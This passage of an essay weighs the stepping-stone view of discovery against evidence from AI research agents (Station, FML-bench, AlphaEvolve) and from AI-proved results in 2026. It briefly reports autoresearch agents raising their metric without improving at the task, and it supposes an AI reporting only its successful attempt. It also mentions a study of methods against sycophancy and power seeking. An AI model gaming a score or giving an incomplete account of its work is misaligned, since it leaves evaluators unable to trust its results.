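The remaining cause is the agents' preference for easy questions, which matters most when they have no score to follow. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) call this the streetlight effect, after the joke about someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Their system, Station, runs six agents built on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The agents choose their own projects, run experiments, and write papers for one another.

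Station adds two ways to keep agents working on a hard question. A supervising agent makes each of the others write a proposal and stick to it for a set period unless they hit a serious obstacle. Every 50 rounds, the agents have to stop and consider whether human researchers would find their work important, and whether they are about to give up too early.

To test Station, Du and Chung gave the agents the main questions of three recent conference papers, without the answers or web access. They had divided each paper into 10 to 12 findings, and they counted how many the agents recovered.

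| Question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2, range across three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing network make plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1% to 19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs follow a simple hidden structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4% to 37.0% |
| How does a network that reads one input at a time remember and forget? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0% to 11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4% to 20.6% |

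The models may have seen the first paper during training, since it came out in 2025. But the rival systems used models that Station also used, so memory alone can't explain such a large difference. All the systems had the same amount of time for experiments.

Without the supervisor and regular reflection, Station's result on the first question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. Agents spent less time on each project, and the biggest losses were in findings that required building on earlier ones. Persistence therefore helped, but even the reduced version did far better than the rivals. The mix of models, the agents' freedom to choose projects and their shared papers may explain the rest of the advantage, but this test can't separate their effects.

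The agents were good at finding what a network represented and worse at explaining how it used that information. In the game, they missed that the network plans forwards from the start and backwards from the goal. On the third question, they often tried to improve the network's memory, which had a clear score, instead of explaining how it forgets.

One of the first paper's authors also rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond its findings, giving 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5, and thought the proposals focused too much on minor details. The ratings suggest that longer commitments can also keep agents working on unimportant questions, although a proposal with a low rating could still lead to useful results.

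### How the remedies compare with novelty search

The memory in *Beneath the Diff* works much like the archive in novelty search, because both discourage returning to what the search has already tried. But an edit still has to raise the score to be kept. The program also develops only one version of the code at a time, so it can't set aside a weaker but different version and improve it later. Quality diversity and the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive would both keep that version.

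Station's commitment period protects weak candidates in another way, by giving projects time to improve when they look bad at first, even if an easier project would show results sooner. This might get an agent past a deceptive stretch if the project was worth starting.

*FML-bench* directly tested a quality diversity agent, OpenEvolve, which is an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve. OpenEvolve tried the greatest variety of solutions of the six agents, but its solutions all stayed close to the starting code, and its results ranked in the middle. The two best agents were a complicated tree search, which improved results by an average of 19.3% of the possible range, and a simple hill climber, which improved them by 19.2%.

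Across all the runs, variety had no significant relationship with performance. An earlier version of *FML-bench*, from October 2025, found that more varied agents did better when they used the same language model. But that version compared agents such as Claude Code, which has its own way of editing code. The later version gave every agent the same editor, so its result is better evidence about search strategy.

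The hill climber did best on tasks where many small changes helped and got stuck when few of them helped. The researchers then built an agent that climbs until it stops improving and only then explores several branches. It beat the other six agents, though they tested it on the same benchmark that they got the idea from. This fits the maze experiments, in which novelty was most useful where following the objective failed.

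Unlike the maze robots, research agents can find out why something failed. Wen and colleagues give the example of an idea that scores badly because its training becomes unstable. An evolutionary search that uses only the score might abandon that direction, while an agent that reads the training log can correct a setting and try again. They therefore favour better reasoning by the agent over a fixed rule for keeping ideas varied, although their evidence comes from small development tests.

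### More variety, but few new methods

None of these remedies has clearly produced a new kind of method. When *Beneath the Diff* applied all three parts of its remedy, the late edits covered the data, the network design and numerical precision, but used familiar techniques. The paper calls them "not necessarily better edits". None of the ideas that passed Prime Intellect's novelty check beat the baseline.

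Wen and colleagues call a few of their agents' ideas "alien". One is to choose training examples by checking whether the weak model's label fits how the strong model groups similar examples. This idea scored 0.75. A person may not have thought of it, but it combines several standard measurements.

Station produced a more surprising result on a question that had no withheld answers. A language model's preference for cats can transfer to another model through training data made up only of numbers. The agents found that the transfer can fail when the trainable add-on to the second model is too large, and that training only the early layers restores it. Du and Chung believe this fix is new. Human researchers had independently reported some of the findings that led to it, so the agents were at least working on a problem that people also thought worth studying.

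The most direct attempt to get new methods was a filter in Anthropic's August study. A language model searched the literature and rated how surprising each proposal was, and agents could test only those rated above 60 out of 100. The best method's rating rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. A rating in the sixties means an unusual combination or a new component, while entirely new mechanisms are rated 81 or higher.

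The filtered search closed 34% of the gap on sycophancy, compared with 23% without the filter, but its winning method did worse in simulated conversations that were not part of the score. On power seeking, both searches closed 41%, and the more surprising method was much safer in those conversations. Each behaviour had only one filtered run, so the differences may be due to chance.

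## Do AI discoveries made by pursuing a set goal refute the stepping-stone view?

AI systems have been much more inventive in mathematics than in the machine learning contests described so far. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems, many of which specialists had worked on for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *Podcast about the Topic* that OpenAI tried the model on about 4,000 set problems and that it solved roughly one in ten, using about three hours of computing on each. Nobody had told it to look for whatever seemed interesting. More famous problems were solved in the next two months. If ambitious goals are as deceptive as Stanley and Lehman think, aiming at them shouldn't have worked this well.

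### Three famous problems

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Each puzzle has *n* switches and a list of conditions. Each condition names three switch positions and requires at least one of them. Solving the puzzle means determining whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying all settings takes 2^*n* attempts, so each extra switch doubles the work. Better algorithms bring that factor below two, but the hypothesis is that no algorithm can bring it arbitrarily close to one.

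In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model discovered its version. The theorist Lance Fortnow explains OpenAI's version in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Leaving out constants, the algorithm takes about 2^(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*) steps. The average factor by which each switch multiplies the number of steps therefore shrinks towards one as the puzzle grows, but extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, the factor is still 2 for a puzzle with 65,536 switches and 1.41 for one with 2^256. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on any puzzle that fits in a computer's memory, so the result matters only for theory.

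VP ≠ VNP is a conjecture about two formulas for a square table of numbers. If the rows are (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20-by-20 table, each formula has about 2.4 × 10^18 terms. The minus signs allow a shortcut that finds the determinant in a few thousand multiplications. In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, at least for methods that only add and multiply.

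On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow calls this the most important result of the year in computational complexity, "for now". Anthropic proved that the permanent needs at least about 2^((log *n*)^(4/3)) operations. This eventually exceeds any fixed power *n*^*k*, which equals 2^(*k* log *n*). The best known method needs about 2^*n* operations, which is still far above the proven minimum.

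Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices by the method taught in school takes about *n*³ steps. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and by 1990 it was 2.3755. Gasarch's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the record in August 2026 as 2.37117. In October, OpenAI's model lowered it to 2.25, a drop about 28 times as large as the total drop from 1990 to August 2026. In November, OpenAI proved that no method can do better.

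Of these cases, the exponent is the hardest to reconcile with the stepping-stone view. Researchers had a clear score to improve and spent decades refining related methods for ever smaller gains, which looks much like climbing towards a local optimum. A model that aimed to improve the same score then beat their best result.

### Where the key ideas came from

According to Fortnow, Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP uses a variant of Strassen's asymptotic spectrum to split the problem into two cases, then handles one with a rank argument and the other with diagonalization. Strassen developed the asymptotic spectrum in the 1980s to study matrix multiplication. Diagonalization constructs something that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. Georg Cantor used it in the nineteenth century to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others.

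Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, adds that both companies' proofs begin with some highly nontrivial "compression", which may account for most of their originality. Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni designed to separate the permanent from the determinant.

This partly supports Stanley and Lehman. Important parts came from other work, and the models didn't use what people had already done towards this particular goal. But the models were working towards the goal when they found and combined the parts. The history of inventions showed much the same pattern, in which goals were better guides to combining parts than to producing them.

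The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of October's 372 problems, at first seemed to involve a much stranger idea. The conjecture concerns large sets of simple equations in which at least 99% can hold at once. Under the conjecture, satisfying even 1% of them is too hard for any efficient algorithm, assuming P ≠ NP. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it since about 2009, described the proof on the night of the release as using "a completely new bizarre code" and called it "alien craziness".

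Three weeks later, after studying the proof with colleagues, Moshkovitz described the new code as "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is a standard way of protecting messages against errors, and researchers in her field often test codes by adding noise. She still regards the construction as the proof's innovation. The code had looked alien partly because the manuscript was so badly written that she needed AI to read it.

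Other proofs continued work that people had already begun. In August, OpenAI's model proved that the chance of winning many copies of a quantum game at once falls exponentially with the number of copies. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) recognised his own 2016 paper as the proof's starting point, though the proof went past the limits of his strategy. OpenAI also solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach OpenAI used.

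AI seems to have supplied more of the idea for a fast algorithm that finds minimum spanning trees, the networks with the lowest total weight that connect a set of points. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song write that a model generated their paper's main ideas with minimal human intellectual help. So these systems can do more than finish other people's proofs, though much of the material was familiar in the cases that experts have analyzed in detail.

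Two companies proved VP ≠ VNP on the same day by similar methods. Simultaneous discovery often means that a result has become reachable from published work, so that any strong searcher might find it. But similar training could also have given the companies' models similar habits, in which case both companies' future results would have the same gaps.

### Having a goal without following a score

Proving a theorem is a goal, but it isn't an objective in the sense used here, because it gives no measure of how close a partial proof is to completion. A proof checker rejects a proof with one missing step just as it rejects nonsense, so the model needs another way to choose which partial arguments to pursue. Even the exponent of matrix multiplication can be used to compare only finished methods, not the half-formed ideas that lead to them.

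The maze experiments showed that ranking every candidate by its distance from the exit can trap a search, and no theorem about matrices changes that. AI discoveries made by pursuing a set goal do weaken the broader claim in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* that having a distant goal in mind is itself a handicap. A searcher that can reason may use the goal to work out what it needs, as Apollo's engineers did.

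Stanley and Lehman could reply that these theorems were only one stepping stone away. They may be right, but experts didn't think so beforehand. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson writes that he never expected proving an exponent above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Gasarch had not considered that somebody might prove 2.25 optimal. If specialists can't tell which goals are near, it is hard to follow advice to aim only at near ones.

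OpenAI's model did not solve about 90% of the problems it tried in October. Noam Brown of OpenAI had said of the August results that the model had failed to solve other major problems, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Trying thousands of problems is a good strategy for a company that would be happy with any famous theorem, but someone who needed one particular theorem from the list would have had about a one-in-ten chance of getting it, and less if it was among the hardest.

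Some results did help with later ones. The October exponent gave researchers a specific number to try to prove optimal. Gasarch had thought 2.37117 too ugly to be the final answer, whereas 2.25 was pretty enough. Progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers, also came in stages. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that AI had narrowed the region where the zeros could lie before Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Anthropic's models in November. It isn't clear whether the final proof used the earlier result.

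### AlphaEvolve's score and archive

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve follows a score much more literally, but it also keeps a varied collection of programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues introduced it in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). A person supplies a starting program and an automatic test that gives each program one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent program from its archive, along with a few others as inspiration.
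2. It shows these programs and their scores to a language model, which proposes changes to the parent's code.
3. It runs the new program and scores it.
4. It adds promising programs to the archive, where they can become parents later.

The archive combines ideas from MAP-Elites with separate populations, called islands, that occasionally exchange programs. An unusual program can therefore survive for a while without beating the best one.

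For some mathematical problems, the programs are search methods. Each gets a fixed amount of time to improve the best construction found so far. A program that makes large, crude improvements can do well early on and be replaced later by one that makes fine adjustments, so no single program has to be good at the whole search.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. Google also used it to find a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, and to cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1% by speeding up a calculation.

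There is little evidence that the archive is responsible for these results. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did worse when every change started from the original program. This suggests that building on earlier finds helps, but a hill climber does that too. They didn't compare the archive with a version that always built on the best program. OpenEvolve, a similar program, got only middling results in *FML-bench*, despite its variety.

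The matrix-multiplication record also shows how pursuing a good score can lead a search away from a larger goal. Applying the 48-multiplication method to ever larger matrices gives an exponent of about 2.79, far worse than the 2.3755 known since 1990. A search that counted multiplications for small matrices could keep setting records without getting close to 2.25.

By autumn 2026, AI discoveries did not always require an elaborate search around the model. Aaronson reports that OpenAI's latest internal model produced October's 372 results without a special system of thousands of agents, though OpenAI did use such a system for Navier–Stokes. Any exploring and backtracking on the other problems happened largely in the model's reasoning, where outsiders can't easily see how much variety it kept.

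### A score that keeps falling

Reducing the loss in predicting text is a long-running objective in machine learning. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports how well its successive base models predict unseen text from the company's own code. Using that data, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

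Standard scaling laws, which predict the loss from the amount of computation and data, would suggest a slowdown. Suppose that each tenfold increase in computation removes 10% of the loss that training can still remove. That part of the loss falls from 1 to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.73. Each step takes ten times as much computation as the one before and lowers the loss by less. If computing power had kept growing at its old rate, the curve should have flattened.

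We can't tell from the curve why it steepened. OpenAI might have increased its computing power unusually fast, found better data, or discovered a few important methods. AI agents might have made thousands of small improvements, or people might have made the main ones. A model trained on more code would also get better at predicting code without improving as much on other text. OpenAI writes that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, but that forecast doesn't explain the gains so far.

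The record makes it hard to argue that pursuing this objective no longer produces progress, since a search stuck at a local optimum would stop improving. But rapid improvement doesn't show that the search is broad, because a narrow set of methods can produce large gains until it is exhausted.

Google DeepMind had given a quite different account the month before. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the laboratory found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

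Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, sounded more impressed in an interview published on November 29, according to The News International. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The October report is better evidence because it includes measurements, though it may already have been out of date by then. Both statements could also be true, because if progress would otherwise have slowed, AI could be contributing a great deal by keeping it steady.

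A steady rise in one company's capability index is also compatible with a steeper loss curve at another, because the two scales measure different things. A constant rise on one may correspond to an accelerating fall on the other.

### Answers that a machine can check

Mathematics suits a directed search because a checker can settle whether a proof is correct. OpenAI's and Anthropic's main results come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. A model can make a thousand wrong attempts and waste only computing time. People still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean means what they intended. Szeider checked this for the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found the statement correct, though for a slightly weaker bound. The metric that the autoresearch agents used during their search is a less reliable guide than a proof checker, because the agents often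 raised it without getting better at the task.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. This fits the evidence from research agents, which improved training programs but abandoned ambitious questions when nobody gave them a score. Much of machine learning falls between these two kinds of task, because a loss is easy to measure but finding out whether an idea still works in a large model can take months and a lot of money.

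People also did part of the work by choosing the questions. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that many of AI's greatest mathematical successes have come on problems posed by Paul Erdős. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to his 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The question is simple to state and turned out to be mathematically deep. Recognising such a question takes skill, and Tang and Yang's agents rarely asked a new question.

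But in some cases, calling a known question half solved gives too much credit to the people who posed it. Most specialists had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and many expected the matrix exponent to be 2. Both beliefs were wrong and may have discouraged people from looking in the right places, so the models started with a question but no reliable hint about the answer.

The other head start is the literature. A model trained on most published mathematics begins with a huge number of stepping stones, made by people with many different aims. Without Strassen's work on matrix multiplication or Cantor's on infinite sets, the proof of VP ≠ VNP might have been out of reach. This is a good defence of past undirected research, but a weaker argument for doing more of it, because directed searches now produce new material too.

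Other researchers have already started using that material. Within days of the 3-SAT result, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali wrote simpler proofs, and Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed that it implies a new result about how efficiently one kind of computing machine can simulate another. But the discoveries people make while working toward a proof may be missing. Jordana Cepelewicz of Quanta, whom Aaronson quotes, compares an AI-made proof to being teleported to the top of a mountain in fog. Someone who climbs it might invent tools on the way or find a useful plant in a hidden valley. If an AI system tried several approaches and reported only the one that worked, anything useful in the failed attempts would be lost unless somebody saved and read its record of them.

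### A prediction made in advance

The P versus NP problem offers a test whose result would be hard to reinterpret afterwards. The question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. For example, a computer can quickly confirm that 300 people on a social network are all friends with one another, but nobody knows a fast way to find such a group.

Fortnow does not expect to see a proof that P ≠ NP in his lifetime, by a person or a machine. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he compares using language models on the problem to getting cavemen to work together on reaching the moon, because there is "too much to do on the way". This is close to Stanley and Lehman's argument. VP ≠ VNP had long seemed a major step towards P ≠ NP, but Fortnow says its proof provides no technique for handling ordinary computation.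 On this view, the theorem that most resembled the goal was not the stepping stone people had hoped for.

Aaronson disagrees. The VP ≠ VNP proofs raised his confidence that P ≠ NP only from 95% to 96%, but after the matrix result he wrote that he felt a proof was not far away. A reader of Fortnow's blog also objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, enough to build many intermediate steps. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow admits that as recently as 2022 he did not foresee AI finding proofs itself. He still thinks P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

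If a model soon found a proof after being told simply to find one, that would count heavily against the claim that no one can reach a distant goal by aiming at it. But if the model had first spent months proving other theorems, and the decisive technique came from one that looked irrelevant, Stanley and Lehman would have a good case that it had needed stepping stones. A long failure would be harder to interpret, since the problem might be too hard for any search method.
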